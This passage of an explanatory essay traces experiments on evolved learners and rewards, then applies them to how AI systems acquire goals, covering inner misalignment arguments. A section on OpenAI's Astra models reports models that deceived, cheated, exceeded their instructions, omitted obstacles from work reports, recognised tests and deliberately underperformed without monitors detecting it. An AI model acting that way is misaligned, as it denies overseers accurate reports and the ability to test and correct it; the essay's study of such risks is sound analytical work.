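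In one task, the network controlled a four-legged simulated robot and had 12,288 connections, so evolution had to set 61,440 numbers. During evolution, the robot was either undamaged or had a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested it with a damaged left front leg. For comparison, they used the same evolutionary method to set the weights of a network that could not learn.

| Body | Distance with evolved rules | Distance with evolved fixed weights |
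|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged (new) | 452 | 68 |

The fixed weights did better on both familiar bodies, while the evolved rules did much better on the new one. But these are the best results from a single evolutionary run, and performance on the new body varied greatly between runs. Najarro and Risi suspected that reliable adaptation would require evolution on a wider variety of damaged bodies, which agrees with Chalmers's findings. In a car-racing game with newly generated tracks, the evolved rules scored 872 and the fixed weights 711. In both conditions, the network's first layers, which processed the image, had fixed weights.

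Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, evolved such rules in a simulation with flat ground and undamaged bodies, then transferred them to real walking robots. In the simulation, networks with evolved Hebbian rules did about as well as networks with fixed weights, with or without an internal memory. A real six-legged robot walked at about 7 centimetres per second with the best Hebbian network, but barely moved in 20 seconds with the other kinds.

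A second robot, modelled on a gecko, walked at 12 centimetres per second on flat ground and 6 on uneven wooden blocks. It still walked at about 4 with both front legs locked. Leung and colleagues tested only the Hebbian network on this robot, so the results do not show how much of its resilience came from learning.

### Learning, or part of the gait?

A network's weights can change without the network learning. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026) studied how the weights change while a simulated robot runs. In the usual design, where the rules update the weights at every time step, the weights rose and fell in time with the robot's stride. When the researchers paused the updates, the robot could no longer move properly. They concluded that evolution had tuned a system in which weights and movement drive each other, rather than creating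 a mechanism for learning to learn.

They also tried slower updates based on activity averaged over several steps. In the running task they analysed, the connection weights changed quickly at the start of life and then settled, and pausing the updates had little effect. When the robot ran into a 50-kilogram hanging weight, which it had never encountered during evolution, its connection weights changed briefly and then returned almost to their previous values.

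Settled weights raise a different doubt, because a separate rule for each connection can encode the weight it will settle on. Leung and Dittrich and their colleagues divided all the weights in a layer by the largest one after each update, to stop them growing without limit. Suppose a layer has two connections whose rules use only the constant D, adding 0.2 to one weight and subtracting 0.1 from the other at each update. After about 30 updates, the weights will be close to 1 and −0.5, whatever random values between −0.1 and 0.1 they started from. Such a network acquires its weights during life, but experience has no influence on them. This is an extreme case, since the evolved rules also respond to activity, but it shows that a network with random starting weights does not necessarily have to learn the solution from experience.

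Dittrich and colleagues also repeated the leg-damage test, using three bodies during evolution and two new ones afterwards. They compared the evolved rules with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that leaves a network's weights fixed after training. PPO did better on the familiar bodies and worse on the new ones. Because the test included no evolved networks with fixed weights, the difference could come from evolution rather than from changing weights. The weights of all the Hebbian networks in this test oscillated, even with slower updates.

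Evolved rules can also differ from one task to another. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), evolution set both the programme from which networks grew and the strength and direction of a Hebbian rule. It favoured a rule that weakens connections between units that are active together when the task was balancing a pole, and learning rates within a narrow range when the task was swinging up a jointed arm. The networks also had fewer connections than networks that evolved without learning (a median of 277 against 328), though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.10). If the difference is real, it could mean that learning had made some inherited structure unnecessary.

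### Tasks withheld from evolution

Robots with a changed body or floor still have the same task to perform. Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, returned to Chalmers's question of whether evolved learners can acquire a new task. In each trial, a network of 70 units saw two binary signals, one after the other, and then had to answer 0 or 1. A task sets the correct answer for each of the four possible pairs of signals, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. A lifetime consisted of 400 trials of one task, with an error signal after each answer, and only the last 100 trials counted towards fitness.

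The genome contained two numbers for each connection, an innate weight W and a plasticity coefficient Π. The weight in use was W + ΠP, where P was the learned part and started at zero in every life. Miconi chose the rule for changing P. The program occasionally nudged a unit's activity at random, and P then changed in proportion to the nudge, the input at that connection and the reward. Selection could therefore change how strongly each connection responded to the rule, but not the form of the rule.

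During evolution, Miconi withheld the task of saying whether the two signals were the same. He also withheld the opposite task, so that a network could not succeed by reversing an answer it had evolved to give. After 1,000 generations on the other 14 tasks, the networks could learn the withheld task within a lifetime, while networks that had not evolved learned little.

The withheld tasks make this a demanding test. A unit that compares the weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can solve each of the 14 other tasks if it receives both signals at once. It cannot solve either withheld task, because in those tasks whether one signal counts for or against an answer depends on the other. The evolved networks therefore learned to combine signals in a way that none of their ancestors' tasks had required. When Miconi withheld easier tasks instead, the networks sometimes did better on them than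 on the tasks used during evolution.

Several controls support the result. With learning switched off, evolution failed even on the original tasks, and doubling the number of units did not help. Evolution still succeeded, though less smoothly, when only the connections among ten units could learn. Miconi also replaced evolution with a single lifetime of 1,000 tasks, in which the network kept its learned weights from one task to the next. This network did poorly, and its performance on the withheld task stayed at chance.

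In 2003, Stanley and colleagues found that evolving fixed-weight networks with feedback connections worked better than evolving local learning rules, according to *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026). Such networks can still adapt through changes in their activity. The 2026 paper notes that the rules in that study did not use reward. Miconi's rule did, which may help explain the different outcome, though the tasks and networks also differed.

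Miconi's tasks all have the same format, and each network encountered only one of them in its lifetime. He described the result as closer to learning what to memorise than to learning how to learn in general.

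## What happens when selection builds the learner's goals?

Selection can build goals that help an individual learn, but the goals that work best often differ from fitness. A learner usually needs some way to tell better results from worse ones. In most of the experiments so far, the researchers supplied this as a correct answer, a reward or, for Nolfi and colleagues' animals, a fixed prediction task.

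Hinton and Nowlan raised this requirement in a footnote. An individual in their model must be able to recognise the useful wiring, or at least tell when its settings have improved. Otherwise it would keep guessing and lose the wiring on the next trial. An individual with ten plastic alleles would then have the right wiring for about one of its 1,000 trials. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that the ability to recognise success must exist before the Baldwin effect can start. They added that some traits now specified by genes may once have been behavioural goals of an organism's ancestors.

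Their model had recognition built in, but an experimenter can also let it evolve. Here, an "inherited goal" means any inherited mechanism that turns an individual's situation into a training signal.

### Two inherited networks

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman gave each simulated animal two networks. The evaluation network takes in what the animal senses and outputs one number rating how good the situation is. Its weights never change during the animal's life. The action network chooses which way the animal moves. It starts with inherited weights, which learning then changes.

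The animals lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and were not given explicit fitness scores. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain that an animal died if it ran out of energy or a predator killed it, and could reproduce once it had stored enough energy. It either copied its own genome with mutations or combined its genome with a neighbour's. The scheme was Baldwinian, meaning that offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned.

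An animal learned in four steps, which it repeated throughout its life:

1. The evaluation network rates the current situation.
2. The program compares this rating with the one from the previous time step.
3. If the rating has risen, learning makes the last action more likely in similar situations. If it has fallen, learning makes that action less likely.
4. The updated action network chooses the next move.

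Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world and published all the settings. In their version, a plant four cells away produces an input of 0.5, which rises to 0.67 at three cells, 0.83 at two and 1 when the plant is adjacent. If an evaluation network gives plants a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, an animal that moves from three cells away to two raises its evaluation from 0.67 to 0.83, and so learns to approach plants. With a weight of −1 for plants, the same move lowers the evaluation and the animal learns to turn away.

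Learning works equally well in both cases, but selection favours the useful goal because animals that learn to avoid plants tend to starve. Even the useful goal is an imperfect guide to survival. Eating a plant removes it, so an evaluation based only on nearby plants would usually drop when the animal ate. A positive weight on the animal's own energy could correct this.

### How long the populations survived

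Ackley and Littman compared populations that both evolved and learned with populations that did only one of these. According to Mitchell and Forrest, the measure was roughly the average time until a population died out. Populations that did both lasted longest, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original paper gave no learning rates, measures of variation or statistical tests. They ran 4,000 trials of each condition and capped each trial at 2,000 steps.

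| Condition | Mean survival (steps) | Median | Trials that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 888 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 347 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 | 799 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 766 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 | 92 |

The three conditions that Mitchell and Forrest describe ranked in the same order as before. But populations that only evolved did worse than those that neither evolved nor learned, and even than animals that moved at random. Evolution shortened survival by 69 steps in animals that could not learn and lengthened it by 61 steps in animals that could.

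Most of the benefit in this replication did not depend on evolved goals. Animals in the learning-only condition inherited nothing from their parents, so selection had not shaped their evaluation networks. They still outlasted animals with fixed random networks by 109 steps, possibly because almost any change in behaviour stops an animal from repeating a harmful action, such as walking into a wall.

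Evolution might also have achieved more without the time limit. An animal with a full store of energy can move for about 333 steps without eating, and a trial lasted at most six times that long, so selection had little time to improve the goals.

The form of the learner affected survival more than evolution did. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tested animals that used two soft if-then rules in place of each network. These animals survived for 1,277 steps with evolution and learning, and for 1,149 with learning alone, which was still longer than the network animals survived with both.

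### From inherited goals to inherited actions

Ackley and Littman also studied how selection changed over a long run, inferring which genes mattered from how much each one varied. Selection removes most mutations in an important gene because they are harmful, while mutations in a gene that has no effect can spread by drift. If selection removes 80 per cent of the mutations in one gene and none in another, and the remaining mutations in both have no effect, the first gene will change a fifth as fast as the second.

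They applied this to the genes for approaching food. In early generations, the genes that made the evaluation network rate nearby food as good stayed fairly constant across the population, while the genes for the action network's initial weights varied more. Later in the run, the action genes stayed constant and the evaluation genes varied.

Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect. At first the animals had to learn to approach food, so they needed a goal that rewarded it. Once they approached food from birth, the goal mattered less and mutations could accumulate in it. Hinton and Nowlan had suggested this sequence in a footnote, in which a goal comes first and an inborn behaviour later takes its place.

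The evidence is indirect. Genes can also stay constant because the animals all share a recent ancestor, although that should affect both sets of genes in much the same way. Mitchell and Forrest noted that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. The replication did not test this effect, and its trials were probably too short to show it.

The same run suggested another effect, which Ackley and Littman called shielding. If either the inherited behaviour or the goal is good, it can protect flaws in the other from selection.

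Suppose an animal approaches plants 95 per cent of the time at birth, but its evaluation network rates being near them as bad. If learning lowers the chance of approaching by one percentage point per encounter, the animal still approaches 85 per cent of the time after ten encounters. If it has reproduced by then, selection against the bad goal is weak. After 50 encounters it would approach only 45 per cent of the time. The inborn behaviour therefore protects the bad goal from selection only while learning is slow or lives are short.

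In the opposite case, an animal has a good goal but approaches plants only half the time at birth. Learning at the same pace, it approaches them 95 per cent of the time after 45 encounters. Its poor start lowers its fitness, but less than if it could not learn.

Because of shielding, good behaviour is poor evidence of a good inherited goal. A better test is to replace the inherited behaviour with random weights and see what the animal learns from its goal alone. Nolfi and Parisi ran this kind of test on a different design.

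### Networks that produce their own training signal

In Nolfi and Parisi's design, inherited units supply the target values for the network's outputs. In the experiment, as Nolfi and Floreano describe it, a robot had to find an invisible target 2 centimetres across in an arena of 60 by 20 centimetres. Selection favoured robots that reached the target quickly, and therefore those that explored well. Some robots lived in an arena with dark walls and others in one with bright walls. Their sensors detected dark walls from about 1 centimetre away and bright walls from 6 centimetres. A robot that turned away as soon as it detected a wall would explore most of the dark arena but miss the edges of the bright one.

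Four sensor inputs led to four outputs. Two outputs set the wheel speeds, and the other two, the teaching units, produced target values for those speeds. The delta rule then moved the wheel outputs towards the targets. The genome contained the weights to all four outputs, but only the weights to the wheel outputs changed during life.

The same inherited teaching weights can have different effects in different surroundings. Take a single connection and leave out the non-linear response of the unit. If the input is x, the wheel weight w and the teaching weight v, the error is (v − w)x, and the delta rule changes the wheel weight by

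Δw = ηx²(v − w)

where η is the learning rate. The average sensor activity was 0.11 in the dark arena and 0.24 in the bright one. With constant inputs at those levels, w would approach v nearly five times as fast between bright walls. By the time a robot in the dark arena had closed 10 per cent of the gap, one in the bright arena would have closed 39 per cent. The two would therefore behave differently, even though they had inherited the same weights.

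The learners did better than robots that evolved without learning, and each did best in the kind of arena in which it had learned. At birth they did worse than the non-learners. Nolfi and Parisi then changed one part of the evolved robots at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random initial wheel weights, inherited teaching weights | The error fell, but exploration stayed poor throughout life |
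| Inherited wheel weights, random teaching weights | Learning destroyed the ability present at birth |
| Teaching units drive the wheels directly | Exploration was significantly worse |

The inherited targets were useful because they moved the wheel weights in a good direction from one particular starting point, within one lifetime. The last result shows that the teaching units did not themselves describe good exploration. The two teaching units and the two wheel outputs received the same inputs with no hidden layer, so with enough varied experience the wheel weights would come to match the teaching weights. The robot would then move as the teaching units specified, which worked worse.

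The learners' behavior at birth also made their sensor readings differ more between the two arenas than the non-learners' readings did. Selection had therefore shaped the experience they learned from as well as the training signal.

Self-teaching does not always help. Nolfi and Parisi reported that it improved foraging on an unchanging grid. Robinson and Bullinaria, in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, cite a reply by Williams and Bounds, who found that simple networks without hidden units did better than larger self-teaching networks on a similar task.

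Robinson and Bullinaria looked for conditions in which self-teaching would be an advantage. Their animals lived through 600-day years with plenty of food in summer and none in winter, so they had to bury some in summer to survive. When the animals could sense the season and their own energy, fixed networks did as well as self-teaching ones. When they could sense only where the nearest food was, fixed networks ate whatever they found and survived for about 410 days. Self-teaching networks buried food early in life, later switched to eating it, and survived for about 450 days.

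That switch had happened only once before Robinson and Bullinaria let each connection evolve its own learning rate. Some animals then regularly survived to the limit of 5,000 days, more than eight years. The changing weights seem to have made up for the missing information about the season, partly by working as a clock. Making up for missing information is a useful function for an inherited training signal, but it differs from a goal such as finding food.

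In *Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks*, Le (2019) put self-teaching agents in a shared world where they competed for food. Evolution and self-teaching together did better than either alone. The inherited part again received only the agent's own sensory inputs, so the agents needed no outside teacher or reward during life.

### Why the best reward often differs from fitness

Ackley and Littman let goals evolve but had no theory of what a good goal would be. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied one for reinforcement learners. A reward function gives each situation a number, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible. The best reward function is the one that gives the learner the highest expected fitness:

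r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole history of a learner that uses reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The outer loop selects r, and the inner loop learns from it. Singh and colleagues tried thousands of reward functions and compared the results, rather than evolving a population.

In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between lifetimes. The agent gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and a meal satisfied it for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step, or after about ten steps on average.

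The most obvious reward would depend only on hunger. The agent would then get no reward when it drinks, and could learn the value of water only if it reached the food before thirst returned. If it walks straight there in five steps, it has a 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, chance of arriving in time. If it doesn't yet know the way and wanders for 30 steps, the chance is 4 per cent.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave these rewards:

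| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore gains 0.04 per step by not being thirsty. Over ten steps that is about 0.4, close to the 0.51 it gains from a meal when it is not thirsty. The first drink improves its reward immediately, so the agent can learn to find water before it has learned why water is useful.

Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Water was useful only because it allowed agents to eat. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but they made water so attractive that the agents neglected food.

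Singh, Lewis and colleagues give a more extreme case in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A bird searches three corridors for a worm that stays hidden until the bird reaches it. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans its moves with a learned model of the world that uses only what the bird senses now. That isn't enough information to predict where the worm will be, so the model predicts food where the bird has eaten before.

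| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

The best reward gave 0.147 for eating and up to 0.989 for an action that the bird had not taken recently in the same place. An action it had last taken there ten steps earlier brought 0.89, six times as much as eating a worm. The reward for novelty gave the bird a reason to keep searching. A small reward for eating was enough, because the bird only had to eat when it was already standing on a worm.

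These stand-in goals compensate for the learner's limits. Singh and colleagues note that a reward based on fitness alone would be enough for a learner with a suitable method, adequate information and unlimited time in a stable world. Even then, a reward that speeds up learning can be better, because fitness depends on the whole lifetime. The best reward never does worse than one equal to fitness, because that reward is among the candidates.

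A reward function also affects learning in ways largely unrelated to what it favours. In a third experiment, agents had to open boxes to get food. The best reward based only on eating gave 0.7 when an agent had just eaten and −0.005 at all other times. Replacing −0.005 with 0 would still favour eating over everything else, but rewards of that kind did much worse. Singh and colleagues suggest that small negative rewards make actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores more. The numbers in a good reward function therefore don't simply show what is good for the agent.

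Singh and colleagues could test every candidate because they had reduced each reward to a few numbers. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* describes how to search a wider space by using mutation and selection to evolve small programs that calculate rewards. The evolved rewards also led to better learning than the reward that defined the task.

### When the environment changes

Selection can give learners a goal that prepares them for a change that happens in every lifetime. In one version of the box experiment, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps and contained food for the next 10,000. The best reward penalized opening a box slightly less than being hungry with nothing open (−0.01 against −0.05). Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the first half of life, even though this didn't improve their fitness at the time, so they could eat as soon as the food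 arrived. Agents rewarded only for eating had to learn to open boxes after the food arrived.

During the first half, the agents pursued a goal that had no connection with their current fitness. They would have behaved the same way if the food had never arrived. The goal reflected what had been useful over whole lifetimes in the environments used for selection, and the learning process included no check on whether it was still useful.

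The effects of a change that never occurred during selection are harder to predict, because parts of a goal that hardly mattered before may start to matter. If thirst no longer prevented eating in the food-and-water world, an agent could do best by staying at the food and never drinking. The reward function in the table would probably lead it to do this, since it gives 1.0 for having eaten while thirsty and only 0.5 for having eaten while not thirsty.

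But that would be luck, because selection in the original world probably did little to set the reward for being thirsty but not hungry. A thirsty agent could not eat there, so it entered that state only if thirst returned just as it ate, which happened after about one meal in ten. If the reward for that state had been −0.05 instead of 1.0, the average reward for a meal would have fallen only from 0.55 to 0.45, and the agent would probably have eaten about as much. In the changed world, however, an agent with the lower reward would have gained nothing by eating while thirsty, and would have kept making unnecessary trips to the water.

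Learning alone cannot correct such a goal if the goal is fixed for life, as it was in Ackley and Littman's animals and Nolfi and Parisi's robots. More experience would only make the agent better at pursuing it. Only further selection, or some other process that changes the goal, can correct it.

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a simple simulated ecosystem in which the inhabitants' reward functions evolved while they went on learning, without intervention from the researchers. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its rewards had at first encouraged, and it responded appropriately to new items in its surroundings.

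## What do these experiments imply for how AI systems acquire goals?

The experiments show that selection for one result can produce learners that pursue another, but they don't show that training an AI system will do the same. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether evolution is useful evidence about AI. The answer depends largely on which part of AI development they compare with evolution.

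### The argument from human evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that a trained system could end up with a goal its developers never chose. Training searches for a network that scores well on the developers' objective, which the paper calls the base objective. That network might itself be an optimiser, which compares possible actions and picks those that best serve some goal. The paper calls this inner goal the mesa-objective. It can differ from the base objective because training rewards good behaviour whatever goal produces it.

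Human evolution is an example of learners' goals differing from what selection favoured. Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies, and eventually produced brains that can plan. People use those brains to pursue food, comfort, friendship and status, and many use contraception.

In 2022 the AI researcher Nate Soares used the same example for a more specific warning, the "sharp left turn". He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point improve quickly and carry over to many new situations, but that its good behaviour would not. Human intelligence proved useful in farming, engineering and medicine, but people did not come to care about spreading their genes as they got better at reasoning.

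The analogy between evolution and AI training can support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that selecting for a result does not guarantee a system that aims at it, and one clear example is enough to show this. The strong claim is that AI systems will diverge from their training objective because humans diverged from theirs. This also requires AI training to resemble evolution in whatever caused humans to diverge, and most of the criticism is about whether it does.

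### What evolution could not reach

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome to the code that developers write before training, and training to a person's lifetime. Byrnes's example is an AI that learns to play Pac-Man. An outer algorithm, probably gradient descent, keeps editing an inner one, which looks at the screen and chooses moves. Evolution and the brain are less like this pair than they seem, because the brain is itself a learning algorithm and most of what an adult knows comes from experience.

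AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the genome cannot directly specify most of what people value. A concept such as family or death forms in the brain as a child learns, so the genome cannot fix in advance which neurons will represent it. The genome can wire in simple responses, such as pleasure at a sweet taste, and learning has to build the rest from these. Gradient descent does not face this limit, because it changes the learned connections themselves.

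Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the human leap in ability had causes specific to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and selection changes the next generation's genes only slightly. Culture let humans start from what earlier generations had learned, which in effect moved them from Baldwinian selection towards Lamarckian inheritance. AI training already keeps what each step adds to the weights, so Pope sees no similar store of lost learning that could suddenly become available.

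Pope's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Some other animals also learn from their parents but haven't made the rapid progress humans did. And AI systems still lose some of what they learn, because what a model works out during a conversation normally disappears afterwards unless someone stores it or trains on it. The experiments give only mixed support for the idea that keeping learned results speeds up progress. Inheriting learned changes helped Wu and colleagues' creatures, but well-matched random changes worked almost as well, though more slowly.

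*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises a different objection, that evolution is not a person and has no goals, so humans cannot have failed to adopt them. We can restate the argument by treating evolution as a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Most of the simulations fit this version because they had an explicit score. Singh and colleagues defined fitness exactly, and the best reward for their agents still differed from it, so the divergence does not depend on treating evolution as an agent.

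### Two ways to match evolution with AI development

In the first mapping, training corresponds to evolution. Each weight update is like a generation, and each task or conversation is like a lifetime. This comparison works best for networks that learn during a task without changing their weights. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes such networks, which have an internal memory. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one task to the next, while the network's activity keeps track of the current task and resets afterwards.

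This resembles Baldwinian selection, but training normally follows a single line of descent and calculates each change instead of trying out random mutations.

In the second mapping, a whole training run is a lifetime, and developers select among the finished models. A model's successor inherits the training recipe, which includes the code, the network's design and the rewards. Developers usually reuse much of the training data too, which is like animals leaving their offspring the environment they learned in.

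| | Training as evolution | Run as a lifetime, new weights | Run as a lifetime, weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One task or conversation | One training run | One training run |
| What receives the score | Behaviour on the task | The finished model | The finished model |
| What the successor inherits | Updated weights | The recipe | The recipe and the trained weights |
| What resets | Memory of the task | All the weights | No learned weights |
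| Closest scheme | Baldwinian, if the network learns during the task | Baldwinian | Lamarckian |

The second mapping is therefore Baldwinian only if the weights start afresh. If they carry over, it is Lamarckian, like population-based training.

A new version of an AI system can inherit part of what an earlier version learned. Large language models first learn to predict text in pre-training, then go through later stages that shape how they respond and act. A developer who is unhappy with the result can return to the pre-trained weights and repeat only the later stages. The new model then inherits everything the old one learned in pre-training and nothing it learned afterwards, so whether a flaw carries over depends on the stage at which the old model acquired it.

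Neither version of the second mapping is ordinary natural selection, because developers change the recipe deliberately. They can find out why a model failed and change the part they think is responsible, whereas mutations arise regardless of why an organism failed. This difference also matters for a broader worry discussed in *The Selfish Machine*, that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and so tends to produce selfish and domineering creatures. Developers who choose between models are closer to animal breeders, who can select for docility if they can measure it.

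### The Astra models

In autumn 2026, OpenAI selected between versions of a model. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions. The model promised a major improvement in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, so OpenAI gave up a gain in ability because of how the model behaved.

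OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the card's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra behaved than the shelved model.

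It is harder to establish what GPT-6.2 Astra inherited. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, which suggests that its weights were trained from scratch. The summary's data disclosures also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but it does not list those releases.

A number after the point in a model's name does not mean that the model continues from earlier weights. OpenAI makes the same statement about independence from prior models in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). OpenAI has also treated models with the same number differently. On 26 October, four weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it published a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System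 Card* (2026).

These summaries follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template includes an entry where developers name the earlier model if theirs modifies one already on the EU market. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the market, so the developer of a successor built from its weights could leave it out of that entry.

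The statement about GPT-6 Astra, the version numbers and the test comparison are compatible with three histories:

1. GPT-6.2 Astra started from new random weights. The step from 6.1 to 6.2 was then Baldwinian.
2. It started from weights that OpenAI had saved before the stages that produced GPT-6.1 Astra. It would then have inherited earlier learning but nothing specific to the shelved model.
3. It continued from GPT-6.1 Astra's weights, with more training to correct the behaviour. The step was then Lamarckian.

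Fifty days passed between the cancellation and the new safety report. That is a short time for training a frontier model from random weights, but work on GPT-6.2 Astra may have begun before the cancellation.

Even if GPT-6 Astra started with new weights, it could still inherit from its predecessors by learning from their output, because OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of its training data. Belew's simulated parents likewise passed on a hint outside the genome.

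### What choosing between versions can settle

Selection between finished models acts on test results, and different goals can produce the same results. Suppose half the training runs with a certain recipe produce a model with an unwanted goal, and the tests catch 80 per cent of these models and never reject a good one. Of every 100 models, 50 good ones and 10 bad ones pass, so about 17 per cent of the models that pass have the unwanted goal. If the tests catch only 20 per cent of the bad models, 40 of them pass and the share rises to about 44 per cent.

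Tests catch fewer bad models if the models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But selecting models for passing tests could favour those that recognise tests, just as good inborn behaviour shielded bad goals from selection in Ackley and Littman's animals.

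Selection also doesn't improve the next training run if the good models differed from the bad ones only by chance. If the next batch starts from new weights and uses the same recipe, half of its models will again have the unwanted goal. A lasting improvement requires changing the recipe or keeping the weights of a good model.

OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes in training, from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Selection alone could hardly have achieved this with so few models. Hinton and Nowlan's population went through 50,000 lifetimes to set 20 connections, while OpenAI announced or shelved three versions of Astra in under three months. Picking the better of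 two models is a single yes-or-no choice, but each model yields thousands of test results that people can study. Most of the Baldwin-effect simulations reduced a lifetime to a single score.

### How much feedback reaches the learner?

Byrnes, Turner and Pope are right that evolution receives very little information from each lifetime. In the sine-wave experiment by Fernando and colleagues, a network took 125 gradient steps in its lifetime, using 250 training points. Each step adjusted 1,761 weights and biases, which makes about 220,000 adjustments in total, but selection received only one number at the end. An animal learns far more than this in its lifetime, and natural selection still acts on little more than the animal's number of surviving offspring.

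However, the critics' contrast combines two differences. Gradient descent gets more detailed feedback than evolution, and in ordinary training it changes the learned weights, while evolution changes only the starting point for learning. MAML separates these differences because it uses gradients to improve only a starting point. On the sine-wave tasks, its errors were similar to evolution's. So if evolution and AI training lead to different goals, the reason may be what they can change rather than how they search.

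Nolfi and colleagues' animals kept learning to predict even when it made them worse at finding food. If they had instead learned from their success at finding food, their failures would have led to corrections during their lives. Ordinary AI training is closer to this second arrangement, because it adjusts the learned weights using the same score that defines success.

The experiments also weaken one part of Turner's argument, because they show that the genome's limits are not the only reason for a goal to differ from fitness. Singh and colleagues could have rewarded their agents for fitness alone, but the agents learned better when they were also rewarded for avoiding thirst. Developers may face the same choice, because the reward that teaches a model best may not describe exactly what they want from it.

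The main gap between these experiments and the case Hubinger and colleagues describe is that researchers built the inner learner into almost all of them. The animals' prediction learning was built in rather than a by-product of selection for food, and Ackley and Littman's animals had a separate network for goals. Lange and Sprekeler came closer, because gradient descent turned some of their networks into learners and not others. This supports the claim that training can produce an inner learner, and that the outcome can depend on chance. It does not show that such a learner will have a goal that conflicts with the training objective.

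### An example with two goals

A network with two weights shows what remains of each argument. Suppose the network rates outcomes, with one weight, h, for whether the user got help and another, a, for whether the user approved. In training, help and approval always occur together. The correct rating is 1 when both are present, so the error is

(h + a − 1)²

Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. The descent stops when the weights add up to 1.

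| Weights at the start (h, a) | Weights after training (h, a) | Rating of help without approval | Rating of approval without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

All three networks end with a perfect training score, but the first rates outcomes almost entirely by help and the last almost entirely by approval, only because their initial weights differed. This result gives Hubinger and Soares a good reply. Gradient descent could adjust both weights, but the data did not determine how to divide the rating between them. Removing the limits of the genome does not solve this problem, and neither would selecting between versions by their training scores.

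The critics can reply that developers are free to add the missing information. If the training data also include a case in which the user approved but got no help, with a correct rating of 0, the error becomes

(h + a − 1)² + a²

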